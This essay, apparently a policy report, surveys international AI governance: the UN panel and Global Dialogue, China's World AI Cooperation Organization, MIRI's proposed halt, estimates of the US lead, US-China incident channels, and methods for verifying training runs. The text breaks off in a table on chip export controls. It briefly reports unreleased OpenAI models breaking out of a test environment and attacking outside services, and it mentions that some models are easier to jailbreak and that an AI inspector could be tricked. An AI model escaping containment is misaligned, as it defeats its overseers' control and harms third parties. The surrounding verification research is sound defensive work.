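The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members who serve three-year terms. It is charged with producing "evidence-based scientific assessments" that bring together existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, according to Arab News' *UN creates artificial intelligence advisory panel*. Like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, it reviews other people's studies, and it cannot require companies to give it access to their models.

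The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting where governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups discuss cooperation and compare what has worked. Unlike the climate conferences, it does not negotiate treaties. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, observes that neither the Dialogue nor the UN's scientific panel on AI can produce binding regulation, and that UN members are not discussing an AI treaty. The United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), a July 2025 draft of the resolution on the two bodies, also limits both to non-military AI.

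The Dialogue may not last as long as the panel. Tanner and colleagues note that the Dialogue's mandate currently covers only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

### What happened in Geneva

All 193 member states could take part in the first Dialogue, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Delegations came from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*, so at least 30 members seem to have sent none. The meeting was still far larger than any of the coalitions' summits, with more than 3,000 participants and over 60 ministers. The United States sent a White House adviser, who spoke mainly about adoption and economic growth. The EU's representative asked for a credible, independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom.

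Rein Tammsaar, the Estonian diplomat who co-chaired the Dialogue with Egriselda López of El Salvador, had hoped for "AI's San Francisco moment", a reference to the city where the UN Charter was signed in 1945. The Dialogue instead produced a co-chairs' summary, which listed areas of growing agreement such as the protection of children and the need to help countries that are falling behind. Participants in a later discussion at Brookings, which Tanner and colleagues summarise, found the debate abstract, but several also saw Geneva as the first real opportunity for governments of the Global South to influence AI governance.

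Over six months of preparatory consultations, governments and other groups sent more than 1,500 written submissions and ranked their priorities. Only governments gave top priority to capacity-building, which means developing the skills, equipment and institutions a country needs to use and oversee AI. Most other groups put safety first.

The ranking covers only those who chose to respond, and Tanner and colleagues do not report how close it was. It still points to a difficulty for supporters of open rules who care most about safety. If legitimacy means letting all governments set the agenda, the agenda may be mostly about access to technology. Access and safety do overlap, since a country with trained engineers can also test the AI systems it buys, but a ministry that spends its budget on a data centre has less left to pay testers.

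### Why the panel makes no recommendations

The panel's members come from all five of the UN's regional groups. Its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. According to the preliminary report they presented in Geneva, policymakers need evidence to govern AI well, but by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late to act. The size of the software tasks that AI agents can complete has been doubling every four to seven months, while reliable ways to control the agents have lagged behind.

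The co-chairs recommended no policies in the report because they thought recommendations would politicise the panel's work. There is a good case for their choice. If the panel called for licences for frontier models, a government that opposed licences would have a reason to dispute the panel's measurements as well. A purely scientific report is easier for Washington and Beijing to accept, and it gives a small country without its own experts the same evidence as everyone else.

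The drawback is that someone still has to decide how much evidence is enough, and the Dialogue has no proposal from the panel to discuss. The panel's planned brief on how well different governance instruments work could partly fill this gap. For example, it could compare the results of voluntary reporting and compulsory testing without recommending either to governments.

### Guterres's call for a framework

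At a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November 2026, Guterres went further than the panel and asked member states to develop a "globally inclusive and principles-based multilateral framework for AI risk management" within a year. He suggested starting with shared safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for independent oversight, according to an AFP report in The Express Tribune, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026).

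The next day Guterres told the Security Council that governments should agree on common baselines for frontier systems and common methods for evaluating and verifying their risks. He also wanted AI companies to be held accountable, as governments already hold the makers of aircraft, medicines and nuclear technology. He left open who would carry out the oversight and whether the framework would be binding, which are the hardest questions to negotiate.

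The timetable is also tight. Guterres's term ends in December 2026, and UN members had not yet chosen his successor when he spoke. Only one session of the Dialogue falls within the year he allowed. AFP described international regulation as "little more than a pipe dream" while the United States and China compete for the lead, and the Trump administration rejects global rules outright.

The Bridgetown summit was a better guide to what smaller countries want. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said that every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. Participants called for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. They also proposed that governments, businesses and philanthropies pay for regional pools of graphics processing units, the chips that do most AI computing, so that every country has a basic level of compute. Sharing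 would suit a Caribbean island, which could hardly keep a large cluster busy by itself.

The summit's final text, the Bridgetown Call to Action, includes a request for more investment in the Global South's AI capacity but does not bind anyone to pay. Still, the combination of requests suggests a possible way to reconcile the two rankings in Geneva. Poorer countries could support safety rules under an agreement that also gives them computing power and trained staff, much as O'Keefe's club would trade benefits for compliance. But under the UN's version, poorer countries would help write the terms.

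### From Li Qiang's proposal to 38 signatories

China has offered its own version of such a bargain. In 2023 it published a Global AI Governance Initiative, which combined respect for national sovereignty with the idea of AI as a global public good. On 26 July 2025, Premier Li Qiang used a speech in Shanghai to propose a World AI Cooperation Organization. According to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*, he warned that AI could become a "monopoly" and urged delegates, many from developing countries, to join China in building a more inclusive system. President Xi Jinping promoted the plan at that year's APEC summit, where the United States skipped the leaders' meeting.

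Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes it as an independent intergovernmental body that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the ceremony, which gave the project some international standing, although the organisation is not part of the UN. Eight more countries had signed by early August. *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, names all 37.

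| Region, as SESEC groups them | Signed on 16 July | Signed later |
|---|---|---|
| Asia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Republic of the Congo, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
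| Europe | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia |

By November the Chinese foreign ministry was counting 38 founding members, according to Yicai's *中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026).

No member of the G7 or the EU is among the 37, and neither is India. But the list extends beyond China's closest friends. Brazil, South Africa, Indonesia, Kenya and Senegal all hold competitive elections. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica only three weeks before signing in Shanghai, so at least one government saw no contradiction between the two. Africa supplied ten of the first 29 signatories, so some participants in the Brookings discussion were wrong to think the organisation had few African members. SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that the members have nearly half of the world's territory and population, though China alone accounts for about 1.4 billion of those people.

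### What the organisation can do

Magliveras's article-by-article account describes an organisation with broad aims and few powers. The organisation covers only civilian AI. Its members are to share training, match countries that need technology with those that can supply it, develop open-source AI together, and "align and coordinate" their AI strategies, rules and technical standards. None of the listed functions involves inspecting data centres or punishing members. Magliveras thinks the organisation could one day adopt binding principles without a new treaty, and that the UN would then find them hard to ignore.

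A Council of all the members makes the decisions and a Secretariat carries them out. Any state can apply, and the agreement sets no conditions, but the Council has to approve each application. Members pay annual contributions on a scale based on the Universal Postal Union's, possibly adjusted for a country's wealth. The organisation can also take money from companies and individuals if the Council agrees and the money does not distort the organisation's purposes. A member can leave with a year's notice.

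The Council can make decisions only if at least two-thirds of its members attend. They first try to reach consensus. If that fails, a proposal needs the votes of two-thirds of the members present and voting. The table shows how many votes this takes if everyone present votes.

| Members | Minimum attendance | Votes needed at minimum attendance | Votes needed if all attend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
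| 29 | 20 | 14 | 20 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 | 26 |

Magliveras gives slightly lower figures, saying that 13 votes are enough among 29 members and one vote among three. But 13 is less than two-thirds of 20, and with two members present, one vote would be enough only if the other member abstained.

The agreement takes effect after only three ratifications. China's legislature approved it on 6 November, as Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reports, and China was the first country to ratify. Two more ratifications would create the organisation, which could then run for some time with very few members. Magliveras worries that this would defeat the purpose of an international organisation.

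These rules give China no veto, and in a three-member Council the other two members could outvote it. China's influence would come from hosting the headquarters, probably paying one of the largest contributions, and supplying much of the technology. The United States once made a similar choice. It could have built a communications satellite system alone, but gave up some control to an international body, Intelsat, for the public relations benefits, according to Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures*.

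### What China offers poorer countries

Xi announced that China would train people from developing countries in AI, set up cooperation centres with other regions and provide an AI-powered weather warning system. Chinese officials also published examples of AI projects in more than 20 countries and an action plan covering eight areas, including computing and security. China was already doing much of this country by country, as Veronika Blablová points out in *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a collection of comments from the Slovak think tank CEIAS. The World AI Cooperation Organization may mostly put existing projects under one name.

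Open models are a more valuable part of the offer. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba publish the weights of many of their models, so a university in Kenya or a ministry in Laos can download a model, adapt it to local languages and run it without asking permission. Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, writes in the same collection that cost and access matter more to many of these users than small differences in benchmark scores.

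This responds directly to the governments that ranked capacity first, and it also benefits China. Blablová expects Chinese norms to spread more through models and infrastructure than through documents, because a country that builds its services on Chinese systems will tend to adopt the practices that come with them. She adds that some leading Chinese models are easier to jailbreak (trick into ignoring their safety rules) than comparable Western ones. By encouraging better testing, the organisation could make these models safer for all their users.

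The offer may not stay this generous. García Herrero points out that developers can charge very little for a model that anyone can download, and that competition is already reducing Chinese AI companies' profits. Participants at Brookings noticed that commercial pressure was leading Chinese companies to open only some of their models, or to release them in stages.

### China's draft export controls

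On 16 October 2026, three months after the signing in Shanghai, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026) reports that these include technologies for models, agents and computing clusters. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one of its aims was to prevent misuse. *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026), from the newsletter ChinaTalk, reports that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect.

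The draft is partly consistent with China's promises. It exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, and it would simplify licensing for exporters of open-source technology. A member that has downloaded a Chinese model can therefore keep using it.

The details are less favourable for a country that wants the newest systems on its own terms. The controls would cover the deployment of restricted models overseas, but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. A ministry could use a restricted Chinese model over the internet, but the supplier would need Beijing's permission to install it on the ministry's own servers. Online access makes the customer more dependent, because the supplier can switch it off at any time.

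China would then be in much the same position as the United States, which also promotes its technology abroad while reserving the right to withhold the best of it. The Chinese controls are still a draft, so their effect will depend on which models the final list restricts and how readily officials grant licences. But the World AI Cooperation Organization does not guarantee its members an exemption if Beijing becomes stricter.

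### Influence for authoritarian states

Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, a freedom of expression group, objects that the organisation will make China's approach to AI seem normal. China promotes cyber sovereignty, the principle that each state decides how to govern the internet and digital technology within its borders. Caster argues that in practice this means deferring to governments that control information, with little regard for human rights law. Standards meetings and training courses for officials can gradually change what other countries consider good practice.

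Thirty-eight states have signed, about a fifth of the UN's membership, and Blablová thinks they could become a lasting bloc of support for China's positions there. Even if the organisation in Shanghai achieves little by itself, its members could vote together at the UN.

Defenders of open rules can reply that a forum without authoritarian governments would leave out China, one of the two countries where developers build most frontier models. Each state's influence also depends on who else joins. If all 38 signatories ratified and 20 democracies then joined, the newcomers could block any decision by voting together, because the original 38 would fall just short of the two-thirds majority needed. The present members would have to admit them first, and Magliveras doubts that countries with their own AI laws, such as those in the EU, will ever apply. Even if Western governments have good reasons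 to stay away, their absence makes it easier for China to lead.

The UN's bodies are less exposed to this problem because no single government designed or hosts them, and their scientific findings do not depend on a vote by member states. But the Dialogue includes authoritarian governments, and any framework acceptable to all of them would probably contain little about surveillance or censorship. Rules against models that help people make biological weapons have a better chance of being agreed, since very few governments want terrorists to have such models.

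### Slow agreement

The first session of the Dialogue took place 21 months after the Global Digital Compact. If AI agents' capacity for software tasks doubled every four to seven months over that period, as the scientific panel's figures suggest, it grew at least eightfold before the governments first met. When a framework takes years to negotiate, the dangers it covers could easily have changed by the time it is agreed.

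However, small groups have not been much faster at making binding rules, and the G7's code for developers is still voluntary. Open membership does not always require everyone's consent either. China's organisation has a two-thirds rule, so one reluctant member cannot hold up a decision. It went from proposal to signature in less than a year, partly because the agreement requires so little of its members.

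A universal framework would stay useful for longer if it set the aims and left technical tests to a smaller body that could revise them often. Civil aviation works roughly this way. A UN agency adopts common standards, and national authorities apply them and license aircraft. AI has no equivalent agency yet.

### Enforcement and the most powerful states

The aviation model also depends on capable national authorities. Most governments cannot test a frontier model, and the states where the developers are based might decline to. Guterres wants "independent and credible oversight", but no UN body has the right to inspect a company. The UN's telecommunications agency has formed a new AI for Good Global Commission of presidents, prime ministers and company heads such as Nvidia's Jensen Huang, but its first priority is the 2.2 billion people still offline.

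Some kinds of cooperation need little enforcement. A country that reports a dangerous failure in a widely used model loses little and may get useful warnings in return. A shared testing method also needs little enforcement, because it saves a small ministry from inventing its own. Limits on training are much harder to enforce, because a company or state that secretly breaks them may gain a great deal.

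Limits of that kind depend more on the consent of the largest AI powers than on the number of signatories, and equal voting can put that consent at risk. Forethought notes that the International Seabed Authority, which governs deep-sea mining and has no weighted voting, failed to bring in the United States. ITER, the international fusion project, does weight its votes, giving the EU 45%, and its members include the United States, China, Russia and India. Weighted votes on AI might make American participation easier, but they would give Kenya or Barbados less of the influence that makes open rules attractive.

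The participants at Brookings doubted that the General Assembly would produce anything substantial unless the United States and China first cooperated on specific matters, such as how to respond when someone misuses an open-weight model. One participant said the UN would most plausibly act like an orchestra conductor, coordinating existing institutions rather than writing new frameworks. That is a much smaller role than the one Guterres proposed in Bridgetown.

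## Whether rules can work without China

Rules that leave out one of the two leading AI powers have a serious gap. If Chinese developers can build dangerous systems outside those rules, a coalition of democracies could restrain its own companies and still face the same systems a few months later. A Chinese-led group without the United States would have the same problem. Some people therefore want the United States and China to agree first and other countries to join afterwards. Others think the United States and its allies should extend their lead first, then negotiate from a stronger position.

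### Why a pause needs both countries

One detailed plan for a US-China agreement comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group whose leaders argue that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would lead to human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes halting progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, until researchers know how to build it safely. Scher and colleagues think a halt would be justified even if the chance of extinction were only 10%.

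The case for including China is mostly that its participation would add more time than that of all the American allies together. By one estimate, if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. It would hardly help if every American ally stopped too, because the next developer in line would still be Chinese. If China stopped as well, a developer in some other country would probably need a couple of years to catch up.

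These figures only describe how long a rival would need to reach the present frontier, and nobody knows how much further away superintelligence is. For a halt to last decades, the agreement would eventually have to cover every country that could build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues expect the two powers to have enough influence to bring the others in.

### MIRI's limits on training, chips and research

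An Executive Council would govern the agreement, at first with only the United States and China as members. It would limit training runs by the total number of arithmetic operations they use, measured in FLOP.

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |

The upper limit is well below the scale of frontier training, so developers could not build more powerful models, but people could keep using existing ones.

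To enforce the limits, inspectors would need to know where the world's AI chips are. Intelligence and law enforcement agencies would look for existing chips using supply-chain records, power consumption and whistleblowers, and members would track new chips from the few factories that make them. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 processors, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. Inspectors would have continuing physical access to the chips at monitored sites, at least until engineers developed tamper-resistant mechanisms that could do part of the monitoring.

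The agreement would also ban some research, because better algorithms would undermine the limits on training. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and anyone could then train it without approval. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, suggests that on a broader measure the rate is at least tenfold a year, which would cut the time to two years or less.

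Probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, so governments could interview them and protect whistleblowers. The research would still be the hardest part to check, since a scientist can have a good idea without buying any chips.

If a state broke the rules, the others would start with diplomacy, sanctions and visa bans. If those failed, they could take stronger measures to disrupt its AI development, but doing so against a nuclear-armed state could start a war.

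Scher and colleagues thought in 2025 that the plan was technically sufficient, but warned that it would work less well if developers first trained AI that could do much of AI research itself. Governments would then have to control how people ran existing models as well as how they trained new ones, which requires much more intrusive checks. By August 2026, IFP had found good evidence that companies were automating more of their research, but only limited evidence that this was speeding up progress, so the limits may already be too narrow. Scher and colleagues also acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not exist and suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures.

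### Negotiating from a larger lead

IFP also wants the United States to prepare for an agreement with China, but recommends extending the American lead at the same time. It estimates the current lead at about eight months. Tighter chip controls could add several months, and preventing distillation about seven more, according to a US industry estimate. IFP thinks the lead could exceed two years in the best case. For that, chip controls would have to add more than nine months, which is possible only if almost everything goes well.

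With a longer lead, American companies could move computing power from speeding up research to safety work, and the government would have more leverage over Beijing. Dario Amodei's proposals rest on similar reasoning. The approach assumes that companies would spend the extra time on safety, and that China's leaders would become more willing to compromise as Chinese companies fell behind. But those leaders might refuse to sign any agreement that fixed China in second place, since a pause is easier to accept for the country that is ahead.

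Recent events offer limited evidence that chip controls do not rule out talks with China. On 16 November 2026 the United States announced new restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. Three days later Xi still met Trump in Shenzhen and called for closer coordination on AI risks. But Xi did not publicly accept any limit on Chinese developers, and analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected the restrictions to test the détente.

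### How far behind are Chinese models?

Both strategies depend on the size of the United States' lead over China. If the lead is six months and shrinking, the United States cannot slow down for long without an agreement. If the lead could grow to two years, there is more to gain from extending it first.

| Estimate of the American lead | Date | How it was measured |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 months (Scher and colleagues) | October 2025 | Comparison of countries' models by Artificial Analysis, which combines test results into an index |
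| "At least several months" (Anthropic) | May 2026 | The company's own assessment |
| 28.5 steps of a cyberattack, against 17 for Kimi K3 (British and American testing institutes) | July 2026 | Average progress through a simulated network of 32 steps |
| About 8 months (IFP) | August 2026 | How far Chinese and open-weight models have historically lagged behind the frontier |

The two estimates use different methods, and IFP gives little detail about the "historical trends" behind its figure, so the lead may not have grown from six months to eight. Estimates based on released models may also be too low. Outsiders could not have ranked, for example, the unreleased OpenAI models that broke out of a test environment in July and attacked outside services, including the AI company Hugging Face.

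Even a short lead can be useful. IFP estimates that AI's ability to carry out cyberattacks doubles roughly every five months. At that rate, a model eight months ahead is about three times as capable. IFP also expected Chinese organisations to be able to widely deploy a model as capable as Claude Mythos by the end of 2026. That gave American defenders about four months from August to find and fix weaknesses in their software.

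A coalition without China could therefore still do some good. American companies are usually the first to build a model with a dangerous new ability, so rules that bind only them can prevent accidents in their laboratories and give defenders a head start. The head start is worth less in biology, where IFP thinks AI is likely to help attackers more than defenders because countermeasures depend on factories and other physical infrastructure. Eight months is very little time to prepare a country for an engineered virus, though it may be enough to repair a web browser.

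### What Trump and Xi have agreed

The US and Chinese governments are now talking about AI, but their officials have described more than they have put in writing. Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to start intergovernmental talks. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) called these the first US-China dialogue on AI under the Trump administration.

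In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. Trump sounded much less interested in rules, writing on the morning of the Washington summit that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) contrasts Trump's statement with Xi's remark a few hours later that AI should always be under human control.

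The summit produced written commitments. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), establishes a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" and promises a communication channel for incidents. SI stands for "super intelligence", the administration's new name for AI in general, so the commitments are not limited to superintelligence in MIRI's sense.

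The Chinese foreign ministry's one-page statement also promised a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue in November, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). The channel is the firmest result so far because both governments put it in writing. But Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it's unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report or what each side would tell the other. If a Chinese model broke out as OpenAI's did, Beijing would still have to decide whether the incident was serious enough to report.

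The record of the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November is weaker. Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but added that they "didn't get into the definition" of "minimum". BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports this as an agreement, which overstates it because neither leader defined the phrase. Ordoñez (2026) notes in *Trump holds press conference after meeting with Xi and Putin* that Trump took no formal questions in China, so reporters had little chance to ask for details there.

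The next day Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he first applied this to "any military decisions that SI makes", then said that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". The second version is much narrower and might still allow a drone to choose and attack a single target on its own.

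Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump* (2026), the official Chinese account, reports that Xi said the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control. It does not mention the minimum guardrails or military decisions. Xi's remarks are compatible with what Trump and Bessent described, but they express what he wants rather than what the two sides agreed.

| Commitment | Where it is recorded | What remains unclear |
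|---|---|---|
| Dialogue on AI (September) | Written statements by both governments | What it can decide |
| Channel for AI incidents (September) | Written statements by both governments | Which incidents count and what each side must disclose |
| "Minimum guardrails" (November) | Trump's interview with NBC | What they are |
| Humans in military decisions (November) | Bessent's interview with CNBC | Which decisions are covered |

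None of this limits what American or Chinese companies may train. It is also consistent with Trump's rejection of global AI regulation, since he can oppose rules written by many countries and still make a deal with one. The leaders were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### What a bilateral deal could cost the allies

News reports on the September and November agreements do not mention any allied government taking part or say whether Washington consulted any privately. The incident channel connects only two capitals. If an AI system caused damage in France or Japan, the new arrangement would not oblige either power to warn the government there.

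Allies also have an interest in what the United States might offer China in return. According to Roytburg, looser chip controls were one of Xi's main requests in September. If Trump agreed, allied companies that had given up Chinese sales at American insistence would have done so for nothing. Taiwan's position is more delicate. Xinhua reports that Trump said at the Shenzhen meeting that the United States does not support "Taiwan independence". Nothing suggests that he was trading Taiwan for cooperation on AI, but Taiwan, which makes most of the world's leading chips, has reason to be uneasy when the two leaders discuss both subjects without it.

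A full agreement like MIRI's would have much larger consequences. It would prohibit the frontier project that Anton Leicht sketched for middle powers, and even a university with 17 H100s would have to keep them at a monitored site. The allies would have to help track new chips, because the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea are central to making them. Yet they would join the Executive Council only if the two founders let them in. Scher and colleagues expect that states with "specific leverage over AI development" might get seats, which would favour the Netherlands over a country like Norway.

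Ryan's objection that a closed coalition of democracies lacks legitimacy applies even more strongly to a council of two. In his Toda Peace Institute critique, he proposes instead that the UN General Assembly start a process on verifying frontier AI, and that the states most exposed to biological and cyber risks help set the testing standards. Under his proposal, a body broader than any one coalition would have the authority to certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary.

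Broader participation would slow agreement, and the United States and China might refuse to give such a body that authority. But allies could reasonably ask for less now, such as copies of any incident warnings and a say before Washington changes the chip controls they help enforce. They would also benefit from a good deal between the two powers, since no ally can stop either one from building a dangerous system.

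### Can each side check the other?

Nuclear agreements show that rivals can cooperate without trusting each other. Ryan points to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the inspections of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which governments designed for adversaries as well as friends. The Biological Weapons Convention is a less encouraging precedent. Negotiators worked for a decade on a text for verifying compliance with it, but the talks collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft.

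A frontier AI training run needs thousands of expensive chips and a lot of electricity, so it is difficult to hide, much like a uranium enrichment plant. Research on better algorithms is more like biology research, where a small team can do a lot in an ordinary building. Agreements on large training runs should therefore be easier to check than agreements on research.

Governments could check training today, but IFP thinks they would probably need large-scale inspections or would have to shut data centres down. MIRI's team accepts inspections as the price of stopping in time. IFP would rather develop less intrusive methods before governments need them, and describes four:

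- meters on a data centre's power supply, which can help distinguish training from running finished models, because training tends to use more power in large, coordinated peaks;
- secure mechanisms inside chips that report what the chips are doing;
- spot checks, in which inspectors rerun a small sample of the data centre's work to see whether the results match;
- AI inspectors, trusted systems that examine secret information, report only whether the operator has broken the agreement, and then have their memory wiped.

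Spot checks can work well even when violations are rare. Suppose 1% of a data centre's jobs break an agreement, and inspectors rerun 300 jobs chosen at random. If rerunning a forbidden job always exposes it, the chance of catching at least one is about 95%. But an operator could leave the forbidden jobs off the list that inspectors choose from. Recording all the data centre's network traffic would make that harder. The other methods have weaknesses too. For example, an operator might disguise a training run's power use or trick the AI inspector.

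amodo, in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI*, describes two early projects. Amodo itself, a hardware engineering firm, is building a pilot system for spot checks on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. The start-up Lucid Computing runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the equipment and publishes the results, including failures. Both companies build this technology and have reason to be optimistic about it, so the published failures will be especially useful.

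IFP wants the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to lead a consortium with industry to speed up this work. The consortium would give engineers access to test hardware, since a single modern rack can cost over $3 million, and eventually build a complete data centre that outsiders could verify. It would also run a contest in which teams sign mock agreements and win prizes for cheating undetected or catching another team that cheats. Defence and science agencies would fund longer-term research. Intelligence agencies would look for undeclared data centres, which meters and spot checks can't detect.

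IFP recommends two modest tasks for the new dialogue with China: drafting guidelines for managing very rapid progress in AI, and discussing which verification methods each country would accept. Companies from both countries already signed voluntary safety commitments at the 2024 summit in Seoul.

Allied testing institutes could contribute to both. Hardware can prove that a data centre is running a particular model, but someone still has to decide which tests the model should have passed. Britain and the other members of the international network of AI institutes could develop those tests together. The network has ten members, including Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Kenya, and IFP wants it to work with China's equivalent bodies.

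The institutes could also serve as auditors. IFP concedes that other governments might trust verification technology less if Americans help develop it. Beijing may be more willing to accept equipment that engineers in Singapore have examined than equipment backed only by an American guarantee. Third countries will have to take part in any case, because American and Chinese developers both use data centres abroad. The White House has asserted, for instance, that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on Nvidia chips in Thailand.

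The main shortage is people. Most of the institutes' experience is in testing models, but verification also needs specialists in chips, networks and physical security. IFP cites an optimistic count of barely 50 people worldwide who work on technical AI verification. An allied institute that hired five good engineers would therefore enlarge the field by a tenth.

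## What control of key inputs lets allies do

Several plans for AI alliances assume that a country can get its way by threatening to withhold something others need. Amodei and O'Keefe would have a coalition use this threat against states outside it, while guywj would have middle powers use it against the United States. The best evidence on both ideas comes from American, Dutch and Japanese restrictions on exports of the chipmaking machines their companies make. So far, allies have had more success in limiting China's ability to make the most advanced chips than in winning concessions from Washington.

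### Weaponized interdependence

Farrell and Newman's *Weaponised interdependence* (2019) gave this kind of power its name. They point out that global networks tend to grow around a few hubs, because new users gain most by joining where others already are. A state with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which they call the panopticon effect, and can cut others off from it, which they call the chokepoint effect.

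Governments can use SWIFT, the bank messaging system, to trace payments and shut out a country's banks. European and American banks built it in the 1970s to make messages faster and safer, and partly to avoid depending on a rival system from a single New York bank. By 2016 it served about 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries.

To use a hub like this, a government needs legal or physical control over it, and laws and officials that can make the company act. The United States, for example, could collect information from internet companies but had no domestic institutions for cutting other countries off. When the hubs are in several countries, their governments may have to act together.

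Like SWIFT, a large cloud data centre lets its operator see who is renting the chips and cut off their access. Reliance on lithography machines is closer to ordinary trade dependence, where the power a supplier gains from being able to withhold goods depends mainly on the buyer's alternatives.

Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines weaponized interdependence as exploiting a position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage. Winning a concession is harder than doing damage. A country that threatens to withhold an input needs the buyer to be unable to replace it quickly. The country must also lose less by carrying out the threat than the concession is worth, or the buyer will not believe it.

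### A bargaining example

Suppose an ally earns $1 billion a month by selling a component to a larger country, whose factories would lose $6 billion a month without it. The buyer has three months' supply in stock and needs a year to develop a substitute. Once it has the substitute, it never buys from the ally again. The table shows what each side loses, in billions of dollars, if the ally stops selling.

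| End of month | Ally's total loss | Buyer's total loss | Buyer's losses still to come |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 54 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 54 |
| 4 | 4 | 6 | 48 |
| 6 | 6 | 18 | 36 |
| 9 | 9 | 36 | 18 |
| 12 | 12 | 54 | 0 |
| 24 | 24 | 54 | 0 |

For the first three months, only the ally has losses. For the rest of the year, the buyer loses much more than the ally, until the substitute arrives and the buyer's losses stop. The ally keeps losing, and after four and a half years its total losses equal the buyer's.

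Suppose the ally wants guaranteed access to the buyer's AI models, which would be worth $10 billion to the ally and cost the buyer $5 billion. If the buyer believes the threat, it should agree at once, because refusing would cost it $54 billion. The ally can hold out for ten months before its lost sales exceed the value of the access. But its position weakens as the substitute approaches. By the end of month 11, the buyer has only $6 billion left to lose, barely more than the $5 billion that granting access would cost.

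Small changes can remove the leverage. If another supplier can fill the gap within three months, the buyer loses nothing. If the buyer retaliates by withholding something worth $8 billion a month to the ally, the ally loses $9 billion a month, or $108 billion in a year, which is twice the buyer's loss before counting what the retaliation costs the buyer. The ally also cannot make the threat if its government has no legal power to order the company to stop selling.

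Real governments have to guess most of these numbers. A buyer that underestimates its losses from an embargo may refuse a deal it should have accepted, and both sides then suffer an embargo that neither wanted.

### Holding back chipmaking machines from China

The United States could not have kept advanced chipmaking equipment out of China on its own. According to CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, China would probably have needed decades to replace the American machines by itself, but perhaps only a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help. Washington therefore had to persuade the Dutch and Japanese governments not to let their companies provide that help.

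The restrictions built up in stages. Most of the dates below come from CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* and *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, and from Timewell (2026), which sells export-control software.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| July 2019 | Under American pressure, the Dutch government cancels a licence to export an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine to China's SMIC |
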